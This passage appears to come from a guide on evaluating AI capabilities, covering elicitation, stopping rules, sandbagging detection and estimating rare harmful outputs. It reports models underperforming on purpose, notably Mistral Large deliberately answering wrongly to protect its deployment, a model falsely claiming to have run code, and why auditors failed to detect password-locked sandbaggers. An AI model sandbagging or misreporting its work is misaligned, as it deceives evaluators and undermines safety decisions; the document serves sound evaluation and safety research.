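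Testers can plot the score against the budget to see whether a larger budget would have helped. If the curve is still rising at the limit, the model could have done more. The security company Irregular, which worked with AISI on the March study, suggests also measuring the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This figure falls at first as the budget grows, then rises when the extra tokens go mostly to runs that have little chance of succeeding. Testers who are short of money can sensibly stop at the lowest point, but an attacker who needs only one success may keep spending well beyond it.

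### Refusals and fine-tuning

A model that refuses a dangerous task gets the same score as one that cannot do it. If it refuses a share $r$ of the tasks and solves a share $c$ of those it attempts, the measured score is

$$S = (1-r)\,c$$

For example, a model that refuses 40% of the tasks and solves half of the rest scores 30%. If the refused tasks are as hard for it as the others, removing the refusals raises its score to 50%.

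Testers need a "helpful-only" version of the model, which attempts whatever they ask. Developers may have to train one specially, because they often teach refusal together with other skills. They should also check that it does not refuse requests. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* found that Meta's models still refused some requests in tests that Meta described as running "without guardrails".

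UK AISI asks developers for the helpful-only version of a model, the version they will release, a way to switch the safeguards on and off, and fine-tuning access. Testing the version to be released shows how well the safeguards work, and testing the helpful-only version shows what someone could do after getting round them.

Fine-tuning is usually the most demanding method because it changes the model itself. Testers train the model on worked examples of the task, or reward it for solving practice tasks, until it reliably uses skills it had shown only occasionally.

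The clearest measurement, though an old one, comes from METR (2024), which ran several versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks with the same simple scaffold. The base model scored 5%, and a version with OpenAI's post-training scored 30%. METR then improved the prompts and tools, and trained a second model to pick the best of eight possible actions at every step. These changes raised the score to 38%, but this eight-point gain may have been due to chance.

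Developers now do much of this training before testers see the model, so a tester who repeats it will probably gain less. METR thought dangerous skills might have more room for improvement, because developers optimise their models for other things.

### Telling a broken test from a weak model

The final score cannot show whether a model failed because it lacked the ability or because something in the test went wrong. Testers can usually find out from the transcript, the full record of what the model wrote, the commands it ran and the results they returned. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) used such records to re-examine τ-Bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, and found that the original evaluations had brought out only about half of the agents' capability.

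METR's elicitation guidelines sort failures by how easily someone could fix them. METR (2024) calls a failure "spurious" if it has little to do with ability and one simple fix would work on almost any task. Such a failure recurs in the same form, and an attentive person without expert knowledge could spot it. A "real" failure has no obvious fix, while a "tradeoff" has a fix that helps on some tasks and does harm on others.

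| What the transcript shows | Type of failure | What testers should do |
|---|---|---|
| The task instructions break off halfway | Spurious: a fault in the scaffold | Repair it and run the task again |
| The model refuses, or wrongly claims that it can't use the internet | Spurious: a refusal | Use the helpful-only version or correct the prompt |
| The scoring program rejects a correct answer because of an extra space | Spurious: a fault in the scoring | Score the run again |
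| The model submits unchecked work with most of its tokens left | Spurious: a bad habit | Show it the remaining budget and tell it to check |
| The model checks every step and runs out of tokens | Tradeoff | Adjust its behaviour on practice tasks, or treat the failure as spurious |
| The tools work, but the model misunderstands a technical idea | Real | Try to fix it on practice tasks, then count any remaining failures |

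METR ran into the scoring fault in the table in 2026. It found the fault by reading runs in which the commercial scaffolds had done much worse than its own.

Under these guidelines, testers correct every spurious failure in the final test, either by repairing the fault and running the task again or by counting the run as a success. This estimates what the model could do after a moderate amount of further work, without the testers having to do all of that work. METR described the guidelines as reasoned guesses and had not yet tried them in a full evaluation.

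Faults can also raise a score. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports finding, only after the evaluation was finished, that an agent included with the τ-Bench software had real test questions among its worked examples. METR requires stronger grounds for rerunning a suspicious success than a suspicious failure, because a developer could otherwise lower an alarming score by declaring its model's successes invalid.

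Large evaluations produce too many transcripts for people to read. *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents* (2026) describes an automatic check for errors, early refusals and failed logins that runs before anyone scores the answers. Software can also search for common refusal phrases, or a second model can sort the failures while people check a sample of its decisions.

A fault in how the model itself is running may leave no clear sign in any one transcript. For example, a provider might run a compressed copy that performs worse. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a network of nine countries and the European Union, recommends comparing early results with published scores and investigating any large difference.

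### Rules for a fair search

Testers who try many methods and report the best score can also overestimate a model. Suppose 20 prompts each have a true success rate of 50%. If the testers try each prompt on 100 tasks and the results vary independently, the highest score will be about 59% on average, by luck.

NAAIMES therefore recommends dividing the tasks into three separate sets:

- two to five tasks for first experiments, which testers read closely;
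- 70% to 80% of the tasks for choosing prompts, tools and settings;
- 20% to 30% for the final score, which testers do not look at until they have made all their choices.

These percentages suit large benchmarks better than small ones. With 100 tasks, the final set might contain only 25, and a score of 50% would have a margin of error of about 20 points either way. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb and accepts that the number of tasks in a set usually matters more.

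*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes how AISI's researchers search for ways to draw out a model's abilities. They first establish a baseline, choose the type of analysis and run a small pilot study. They then look for obvious failures and fix them, make sure the model is using suitable tools, and work through the prompting techniques that might help. They report methods that failed as well as those that worked, so that colleagues don't repeat the failures.

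AISI also puts more effort into drawing out abilities when it is considering a more capable attacker. An amateur may be able to copy a prompt from the internet, while a well-funded group can build a system of cooperating agents. Testing with prompts alone may be adequate for assessing what the amateur could do, but not what the group could do.

### Why the result is still a lower bound

Let $s(m)$ be a model's true success rate with elicitation method $m$. Testers try a set of methods $T$, which is part of the larger set $A$ of all the methods that anyone could use. Then

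$$\max_{m \in T} s(m) \;\le\; \max_{m \in A} s(m)$$

Even a perfectly accurate test finds only the best performance that the methods tried so far can draw out, which may be less than the model can do. Trying another method can raise this result but never lower it. The result matches the model's full ability only if the testers have already tried the best method, which they have no way to confirm. Luck, leaked answers and cheating can still push a measured score above the model's real ability, so testers have to rule these out before they treat the score as a lower bound.

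The bound rises after the test date even if nobody changes the model, because people invent new methods and computing gets cheaper. *The Elicitation Game* notes that researchers have drawn new capabilities out of models long after their release.

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) measured such improvements by estimating how many times more computing power a developer would have needed to get the same result by training a bigger model. If adding a method to a model trained with computing power $C$ makes it match a model trained with $C'$ without the method, the compute-equivalent gain is $C'/C$.

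Toolformer was a small model fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. It beat GPT-3 on questions about facts, mathematics and dates, although GPT-3 took about 20 times as much computing power to train. The fine-tuning used about 0.1% of the computing power of Toolformer's original training.

Most of the methods that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. The researchers took their data from other papers and had little confidence in any single estimate. Most of the gains were also limited to one kind of task. For example, giving a model a calculator doesn't make it better at chemistry.

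Later experiments have mostly measured test scores instead, so nobody can convert their results directly into these units. Larger token budgets made a big difference to AISI's hacking results, but specialised scaffolds made almost none to METR's, probably in part because METR already had competent scaffolds and generous budgets. A planner therefore can't use one standard allowance for future methods and should estimate the allowance for each skill and set-up.

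### When to stop, and when to test again

No search can be complete, so testers need a rule for when to stop. Suppose the company tests Wren again in May and asks it outright to break into practice systems. The testers measure Wren's time horizon for such tasks, and after each two-week round they fix the most important causes of failure. The figures for Wren here are invented.

| Round | Main changes | Time horizon | Gain |
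|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None: plain prompt and basic tools | 1.0 hours | |
| 1 | Repaired tools, no refusals | 2.0 hours | 100% |
| 2 | Debugging software and a larger token budget | 3.0 hours | 50% |
| 3 | A better scaffold and better prompts | 3.6 hours | 20% |
| 4 | Fine-tuning on practice tasks | 3.9 hours | 8% |
| 5 | More fine-tuning and small repairs | 4.0 hours | 3% |

The testers decided beforehand to stop after two rounds in a row with gains below 10%, so they stop after round 5. Requiring two rounds keeps them from giving up after one unlucky idea. In the last three rounds, each gain was about 40% of the one before. If that continued, all further rounds together would add only about 2%.

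Gains can shrink simply because the testers have left the best method until last. The rule should therefore apply only after they have tried every kind of method and the score has stopped rising with the token budget. METR also requires testers to have fixed all spurious failures and dealt with every other major type of failure. If new types keep appearing, they must instead have dealt with at least the five most important causes.

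Shrinking gains show only that the known methods have little more to add, so the company also needs a margin for methods that nobody has found yet. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* tries to predict future gains but states that this involves a lot of guesswork.

A more direct way is to retest an old model with current methods. Suppose one of Wren's predecessors had a time horizon of 1.5 hours when tested a year ago and reaches 3 hours now, with the same weights. New methods have doubled its result in a year, so the company assumes that they could do the same for Wren and plans as if Wren's time horizon were already 8 hours.

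This margin brings the next test forward. Suppose the dangerous level is 32 hours, the doubling time is 120 days, and testing and safeguards together take 90 days, as in the earlier example. The formula for the longest safe gap then gives:

| Level the company uses | Doublings left before 32 hours | Longest safe gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour, from the plain prompt | 5 | 510 days |
| 4 hours, after five rounds | 3 | 270 days |
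| 8 hours, with the margin | 2 | 150 days |

AISI's increase from 2 hours to 14 is about 2.8 doublings. At 120 days per doubling, a low token limit alone would make the gap appear about 337 days longer than it is.

The margin may count some progress twice. If the 120-day doubling time comes from tests that used the best methods of their day, it already includes part of the improvement in methods. A company could use a smaller margin if it can separate improvement in methods from improvement in models. Otherwise, it should accept the earlier test, because testing early is better than finding an ability too late.

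At the end, METR wants the testers to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically and that they believe their margin is large enough. Ideally, a second team then tries to beat the score. If that team got Wren to 12 hours, the margin would already be too small, and the longest safe gap would fall to about 80 days even with no allowance for new methods.

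## Checking whether a model underperforms on purpose

The methods described so far work best on a model that is trying to do well. If a model sandbags, meaning it underperforms on purpose, a better prompt or a larger budget may not reveal what it can do. If nobody notices the sandbagging, the developer may release a dangerous model with too few safeguards.

A developer could train a model to sandbag on safety tests, much as Volkswagen hid the high emissions of its cars. A model could also work out that a high score would lead to restrictions, and deliberately answer wrongly. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) mentions two ways something very similar can happen by accident. An attempt to remove a dangerous skill may only suppress it, and training a model not to refuse requests may leave it complying but underperforming.

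To try out detection methods, researchers use model organisms that they have trained to underperform, with a known way of bringing the ability back.

### Password-locked models

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password. Without the password, the models imitated a much weaker model. Most of the locked models had about 7 billion parameters, and the tasks included programming, mathematics, explaining mistakes in code, and multiple-choice questions. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden ability without using the password.

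Fine-tuning on correct answers worked very well. On tasks with long answers, one worked example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a model can learn much less from a single letter than from a full solution. Examples from one subject often unlocked other subjects, even when each had its own password, but examples from a subject the researchers had never locked did little.

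The fine-tuning examples had to be good. When they came from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked models ended up performing better than Llama 7B but often far below what they could do with the password. This supports Barnett and Thiergart's doubts about fine-tuning for skills that no human has.

Testers who can recognise a correct answer but can't write one can use reinforcement learning instead. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and on explaining mistakes. It did worse on mathematics, where the locked models produced few correct solutions to reward. In one version, each round drew 640 answers and trained the model on the best 64. If a model gets one answer in 10,000 right, only about 6% of rounds would include a correct answer.

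Greenblatt and colleagues also trained some very small models with the lock in place from the start. These needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked by later fine-tuning. An ability that a model learns to hide over its whole training may therefore be harder to recover than these experiments suggest.

*The Elicitation Game* (2025) tried several ways to recover the ability from models with a more robust lock. According to Taylor and colleagues, fine-tuning still worked, but steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity while it runs, failed.

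### Adding noise to the weights

Fine-tuning requires correct examples for every kind of task. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method that needs none. It adds small random numbers to a model's weights and runs the benchmark again. Noise should rarely raise the score of a model that is already doing its best. In a sandbagging model, noise may raise the score by disrupting the tendency to underperform before it damages the skill.

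They tested 100 noise levels with five random draws each and calculated an improvement ratio,

$$\phi = \frac{m}{b}$$

where $b$ is the score without noise and $m$ is the best score with it. Honest models often score slightly above 1, because $m$ is the highest of many runs and some of them are lucky.

| Model and how it came to underperform | Benchmark | Ratio when honest | Ratio when sandbagging |
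|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium, instructed | School science | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Mistral-7B, instructed | Hazardous knowledge | 1.05 | 2.48 |
| Llama-3-8B, instructed | Hazardous knowledge | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| DeepSeek-7B, password-locked | School mathematics | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral Large, not instructed | School mathematics | 1.08 | 1.52 |

A simple classifier that used only this ratio was right 96% of the time on models left out of its training. But many of these cases were easy. Phi-3-medium, for example, was instructed to get most of the questions wrong. Since no score can exceed 100%, its ratio of 10.29 means that it started below 10%, well under the 25% that guessing would give on a typical four-option test.

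The Mistral Large result is more interesting because nobody told the model to underperform. Its instructions asked for its best performance, but while looking through files it found a developer's note saying it would not be deployed if it did too well at mathematics. It then solved 20 of 30 problems. With noise added, two copies solved all 30. Luck could explain some of this improvement, because the test was small and these were the best of many noisy runs. But the written reasoning makes luck a less likely explanation. Without noise, the model sometimes wrote that it would answer wrongly to protect its deployment, while the two copies that solved every problem never mentioned the incentive.

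The effect was much smaller when Taylor and colleagues tried noise on two password-locked models with 70 billion parameters. The average ratio was 1.09 on tasks where the models held back and 1.04 where they did not, and the individual results overlapped so much that no cut-off would have separated the two groups. The method also takes up to 500 runs of each benchmark, which is practical for short questions but not for tasks that last hours. Its advantage is that it produces correct answers. If a noisy copy also does better on fresh questions, testers have shown that the model can do at least that well, whatever the reason for its original low score.

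### The 2025 auditing game

These experiments mostly compared a sandbagging model with the same model behaving honestly. A real evaluator has an unfamiliar model and no honest copy to compare it with. Taylor and colleagues describe a game between two teams that UK AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic ran to imitate that situation.

The red team prepared two password-locked models that sandbagged and three honest models, two of which had odd habits that might look suspicious. Each sandbagging model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with its password than without it on at least one task. Each honest model could score no more than five points below the model it came from.

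The blue team had to state how likely each model was to be sandbagging, and on which tasks. It could compare the models only with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model that it knew to be honest. It had 160 person-hours for a first phase, in which it could not train the models, and 80 for a second phase, in which it could. To win, it had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to each of the two sandbagging models and at most 50% to every honest model, with evidence that a referee found clear enough.

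| Model | What it was | Blue team's estimate, first phase | Blue team's estimate, second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Honest, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Honest, but switched languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking tasks, with Baobab's odd habits | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest copy of the small comparison model, made to look larger | 95% | 95% |

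The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. If it had called all five honest, it would have got three right. After the first phase it wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar solved 31% of the hacking tasks without its password and 58% with it.

The rules rewarded extreme estimates, so the team was probably less certain than the table suggests. It was also a single team judging five models, which is too few to calculate error rates. But the game did show how each kind of evidence can go wrong. The teams examined ten methods in all:

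| Method | What testers did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript analysis | Looked for deliberate mistakes, by hand and with AI agents | Nothing suspicious on Cedar, and false alarms on honest models |
| Prompting | Tried worked examples and 16 other prompts | Yew improved more than Cedar |
| User personas | Had models write the user's side of a conversation, in case they gave something away | No useful difference |
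| Deception probes | Looked for internal signs of dishonesty | High on Cedar, misleading on Baobab, useless on Oak |
| Sandbagging probes | Looked for internal signs of deliberate failure | About as useful as deception probes, and missed Oak |
| Noise injection | Added noise to the weights | Small gains with and without sandbagging |
| Sparse autoencoders | Split internal activity into features that people can interpret | Some suspicious features, but also one on an ordinary model |
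| Training on the same task | Trained on one correct answer | Full performance from both sandbagging models, and gains on some honest ones |
| Training on a different task | Checked whether gains carried over | Worked on Cedar but not on Oak |
| Training against refusals | Trained models to comply with harmful requests | No gains, and lower scores on most tasks |

Noise injection, sandbagging probes and sparse autoencoders were tried only after the game, when everyone knew the answers, so those results are weaker evidence of what a blue team could achieve in a real audit.

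### Why the blue team could not tell them apart

Reading transcripts had worked in an easier trial game. One model there made programming mistakes that looked deliberate, such as leaving the last row out of a table, and the blue team rated it 91% likely to be underperforming on purpose. In the final game, Cedar's mistakes looked like a smaller model's genuine mistakes, so the transcripts contained no sign that they were deliberate.

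By contrast, the team found many apparent signs of deliberate underperformance in the honest models. An AI agent reading Baobab's transcripts treated the model's score of 49.9% as suspicious because it was so close to half. The team distrusted Yew because it repeated commands that had already failed, although Yew was a copy of the model the team was using as its honest standard. The team expected a larger model to be more capable, and mistook ordinary weakness for concealment.

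Prompting gave the team its most misleading results. Honest models also improved with new prompts, though the team had assumed they would gain little. Different honest models responded to different prompts, and some improved with prompts unrelated to the task. There were also too many combinations of model, prompt and task for the team to repeat each one often enough to rule out chance.

In the first phase, linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, came closest to succeeding. The blue team trained them on statements that a model made while playing an honest or a dishonest character. Cedar's probe scores were high across many tasks, but the probes also reacted to double negatives, and the team could not subtract that effect. It therefore gave the probes little weight, although relying on them more would have made its predictions somewhat better.

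False alarms matter even more when sandbagging is rare. Suppose 20 models in 1,000 sandbag, and a method flags 90% of sandbagging models and 20% of honest ones. It flags 18 sandbagging models and 196 honest ones, so only about 8% of the flagged models are sandbagging. In the game, two models in five were sandbagging, so a method whose false alarm rate looks acceptable there could be useless in practice.

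### What one correct example can and cannot show

In the second phase, the blue team picked a problem that a model struggled with and trained the model repeatedly on one correct solution from a stronger Claude model. The team kept the version that scored highest on the benchmark. After this training, Cedar did better on every task the team trained it on than it had when given its password. The blue team had no time to train Oak on hacking, but tests after the game showed that doing so would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points.

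One example can't teach a model to program or to hack. Most likely, the locked models already had both a weak and a strong way of answering, and the example only changed which one they used.

Honest models can also gain from an example, because it shows them the answer format, how much to reason and how to use the tools. Baobab gained 10 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and the small comparison model gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. On noughts and crosses, almost any model could reach nearly 100%, because the opponent always replied the same way and the model could repeat the winning moves. Keeping the best version after training also favours versions that scored well by luck.

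The gain that testers see is therefore a sum,

$$\Delta = h + u + l$$

where $h$ is the ability the model was holding back, $u$ is ordinary poor elicitation, and $l$ is whatever the example taught it or luck added. Proving sandbagging requires $h$ alone, but the test gives only the total. No cut-off solves this. Baobab's honest gain of 10 points was larger than the 8 points that Cedar's password restored on the same questions. Oak's gain was also nearly three times the 13 points that its own password restored.

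Testers don't need to know $h$ to make a safety decision. To judge how dangerous the model could be, they want to recover both hidden and poorly elicited ability, so they can use the higher score without knowing why the first one was low. They only have to keep luck and copied answers from inflating it by using separate questions for the final score, as in ordinary elicitation. Training is therefore more useful for removing sandbagging than for proving it.

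The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* points out that proof of deliberate underperformance still matters, because a model that hides its abilities may deceive people in other ways. Training may also be impossible, since outside testers often have no access to it and nobody can write a perfect example for open-ended work such as research. Examples from an easier task are a poor substitute. When the blue team trained Cedar on science questions, its hacking score rose by 17 points, but training Oak on other tasks did not improve its hacking.

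### Detection results from 2026

Two newer methods, one for recovering hidden abilities and one for looking for hidden behaviours, change few or none of a model's weights. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) made three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters underperform in four ways, then recovered the ability by changing their internal activity while they ran. The weights stayed the same, so the gain could not have come from learning from a training example. Testers would still have to check how often the same change helps an honest model.

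Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, measure how easily a model picks up a behaviour. They train it on blatant examples of the behaviour but let only a small share of the trainable weights change, usually 3% to 25%. A model that already has the behaviour should need fewer changes. For example, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. Training 5% of the trainable weights brought out 64% as much of this behaviour as training all of them. For two behaviours the model was not known to have, the figure was 0%.

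This could help testers look for a tendency to underperform, because examples of poor work are easy to produce. But Kane and colleagues did not test hidden abilities. The closest behaviour they studied was laziness, in which a model completes only part of a task. They compared five models with different hidden behaviours, training 5% of the weights. None learned laziness well, including the one that already had it. They also did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit.

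An easier method is to look at the answers themselves. On a test with four options, guessing gives 25%, so a model that scores 10% on 100 questions is almost certainly identifying some correct answers and avoiding them. Underperformance is rarely this obvious. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) describes a pilot in which small models were told to underperform, and none of 12 test conditions gave a score significantly below chance. Llama-3-8B did show a different sign of underperforming, choosing options E and F for 58% of its answers. According to the paper, this sign is unlikely to be dependable against more sophisticated models.

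### From trained sandbaggers to ordinary models

These results depend on how closely the organisms resemble a model that underperforms for its own reasons. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues that if an organism is trivial to unlock, a method's success on it shows only how weak the organism is. This criticism partly applies to the single-example result, since Cedar and Oak both came from the same Llama model and used the same general kind of lock.

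A password-locked model follows a learned rule, whereas a model that sandbags on its own initiative would probably have to work out when to fail, on which tasks and how badly. If it does this in its chain of thought, testers can read it, as they could with Mistral Large. It might also have a clearer internal representation of what it is doing, which would make probes more useful. However, training on a single example might not remove its reasons for holding back, and nobody has tested this on a naturally sandbagging model.

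A few models have underperformed without being instructed or specially trained to. Tice and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet underperformed in order to be helpful, a goal it had acquired in training. In that experiment and the one with Mistral Large, researchers deliberately gave the model a reason to fail. These experiments show that models can respond to such a reason, but not how often one comes up in ordinary testing.

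Taylor and colleagues think that today's models probably could not sandbag undetectably without being trained to, though they give no firm assurance. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview included checks for sandbagging and found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. The strength of the evidence in a system card depends on the checks behind it. The auditing game suggests that a clean result from reading transcripts is weak evidence, and that a clean result after training on the dangerous tasks is considerably stronger. A system card should therefore state the method, the tasks and the number of trials as well as the verdict.

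### An order of checks

Testers should first fix ordinary faults and remove refusals, because otherwise any later gain in performance will be hard to interpret. They can then start with the checks that need the least access to the model and stop once they have enough evidence to make their decision.

| Check | What a positive result permits testers to say | What a negative result permits them to say |
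|---|---|---|
| Read the chain of thought and transcripts | If the model wrote that it would fail and then did, it underperformed on purpose in those runs | It wrote down no such plan |
| Look for scores below guessing and odd answer patterns | The model may know more than it shows, or something in the test is broken | Very little |
| Change what the model is told about the consequences of a high score | It underperforms in response to that incentive | It did not respond to this incentive, or did not believe it |
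| Use probes and noise | This task deserves closer investigation | Very little on its own |
| Train on one correct example, and do the same with a trusted model | The model can do at least this well | The model has no easily unlocked ability on this task |

The best way to prove that a model underperforms on purpose is to change the consequences of its performance, because the task stays the same and only the model's reason to fail changes. Tice and colleagues made this comparison with Mistral Large. In one version, the developer threatened in a note not to deploy the model if it did too well, and in the other, not to deploy it if it did badly.

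Suppose the company tries both notes on Wren, with 100 hacking tasks each time. Wren solves 31 tasks with the first note and 33 with the second, a difference that chance could easily explain. The company then trains a copy of Wren on one correct solution to a separate task, and the copy solves 52. The same training raises a trusted model's score from 20 to 28.

The company can now say that Wren can solve about half of these tasks, give or take 10 percentage points. It still doesn't know whether Wren was sandbagging. The trusted model also improved, so Wren may just have had more to gain from the example, but sandbagging remains possible because Wren may not have believed the notes. The company should plan its safeguards around the 52 and keep trying to explain the 31.

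## Searching for behaviours that are rare or need a trigger

A model can pass a test without hiding anything if the behaviour being tested for is too rare to appear, or if the test never includes the condition that triggers it.

### How many trials a rare behaviour needs

As in the example of Wren's break-ins, the chance of seeing a behaviour of probability $p$ at least once in $n$ independent trials is

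$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For this chance to reach 95%, $(1-p)^n$ has to fall to 0.05, which means that $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, and $\ln 0.05$ is about $-3$, so

$$n \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

Statisticians use the same result in reverse and call it the rule of three. After $n$ trials without a case, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about $3/n$.

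Testers need about 30,000 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 uses. If a behaviour occurs once in a million uses, the same number of trials has only a 3% chance of showing it, and testers would need about three million trials to have a 95% chance of finding it before release. Yet if people use the model ten million times a day, that behaviour occurs about ten times daily.

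Developers can get many realistic trials from their own records. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took anonymised ChatGPT conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a newer model write the next reply. Many of these conversations contain requests no tester would have thought of. The rates predicted this way were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release, across three releases and 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

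The rule of three assumes that someone notices every case. Williams and colleagues were more cautious when they searched about 700,000 samples of real use of GPT-5.4 for new kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed that they would notice a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. They found none, which on those assumptions rules out new kinds that occur more than once in 35,000 samples. The rule of three would have given a limit of once in 233,000. A misbehaviour just below the once-in-35,000 limit could still occur nearly 300 times in ten million uses.

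Outside testers rarely have such records, but they can use public ones. Predictions based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions based on OpenAI's recent data.

### Repeating the same request

A behaviour can also be rare because the model produces it only occasionally in reply to the same request. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a model that refuses a harmful request once may comply when it receives the same request again.

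In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When they took only the most predictable answer to each request, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they took 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

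Sampling 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They steered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then corrected for the change. If $p(x)$ is the probability of an answer $x$ from the original model and $q(x)$ its probability from the steered one, the estimated rate of harmful answers from $k$ samples is

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

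where $h$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one. Suppose harmful answers have a probability of 1 in 10,000 in the original model and 1 in 10 in the steered one. Testers who draw 500 steered answers see about 50 harmful ones, and if each counts as a thousandth of a case, the estimate comes out at 1 in 10,000. With 500 ordinary answers, they would have had only a 5% chance of seeing even one.

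The method's estimates generally matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires the model's weights and another model that can detect harm. Angell and colleagues tried it only on single exchanges with models that do not reason before they answer.

They also had another model reword the requests without trying to make them more effective. Phi-4's estimated chance of answering one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most harmful of 25 rewordings. The lower figure is too small to check with 10,000 direct samples, but the difference is large enough to matter even if that figure is off by a factor of a hundred. Testers with a fixed budget should therefore divide it between rewording requests and repeating them.

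### Forecasting from the worst cases in a small sample

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures that a small test had not produced. They estimated each request's elicitation probability, the chance that a single reply to it shows the behaviour. A request with a probability of 1 in 1,000 usually looks safe in a test but is more dangerous than one with a probability of 1 in a billion.

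The forecast uses only the ten requests with the highest probabilities. It converts each probability $p$ into a score,

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

which rises as $p$ rises. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, the highest score often grows in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests:

$$\psi_{\max}(n) \approx A + B \ln n$$

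Testers fit $A$ and $B$ to the ten requests and extend the line. For example, suppose the highest probability among 1,000 requests is 0.1% and the score on the fitted line rises by 0.5 for every tenfold increase in requests.

| Number of requests | Highest expected elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (tested) | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 1.5% |
| 100,000 | 7.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 21% |

A developer that looked only at the tested requests would see a model that almost never fails. The forecast is about a 20% chance that at least one of a million requests would make it fail.

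Jones and colleagues mostly tested this with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and measured the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence. When they used 900 requests to predict the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time, and across all test sizes it was that close 72% of the time. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

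In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers counted any reply that contained a key piece of the instructions. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

Even with a tenfold margin of error, a developer can use the forecast to judge whether to expect one failure a year or one an hour. The method has only been checked up to a thousand times the size of the test, and only with requests of the same kind as those in the test. If attackers change their approach after release, the line may no longer apply. The method also can't predict a sudden jump. If a model behaves perfectly except when it sees a secret phrase, the ten worst requests without the phrase can't be used to predict how the model will behave when it sees the phrase.

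### Stopping when the result looks clear

The rule of three is valid if testers fix the number of trials in advance, but they often decide whether to continue based on the results so far.

Suppose a model misbehaves on 1% of tasks. It has only a 5% chance of completing 300 tasks without misbehaving, so a clean run of that length is reasonable evidence, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%. But suppose the testers blame each failure on the wording of a task, make a trivial change and start again. After 20 attempts, they have a 63% chance of at least one clean run. If they report only that run, the 95% confidence figure is meaningless.

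Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, point out that someone who keeps checking an ordinary significance test after every result is certain to get a false alarm eventually. They propose a test that remains valid however often testers check it and whenever they stop. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains the principle as a bet against a claim in a game that is fair if the claim is true, so large winnings are evidence that the claim is false.

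For example, suppose a developer claims that its model handles at least 90% of cases correctly in every large group of cases. A tester starts with one unit of money and bets that the true figure for some group is 70%. Each failure multiplies the money by $0.3/0.1 = 3$, and each success multiplies it by $0.7/0.9$, or about 0.78. If the true figure is 90%, the average multiplier is

$$0.9 \times \frac{0.7}{0.9} + 0.1 \times \frac{0.3}{0.1} = 1$$

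so the tester can't expect to gain. The chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is then at most 1 in 20. Four failures in nine cases would take it to about 23, and the tester could stop there and reject the claim. The tester may choose each new case in the light of earlier results, as long as the choice comes before the answer.

A separate bet, which starts only after an agreed number of cases, tests whether the model has passed. A pass shows only that this tester's search method did not find a weak group. In the experiments, models with a real weakness often passed when the search was poor. A search aimed at the weakness's known location needed only 15 to 25 cases to find it.

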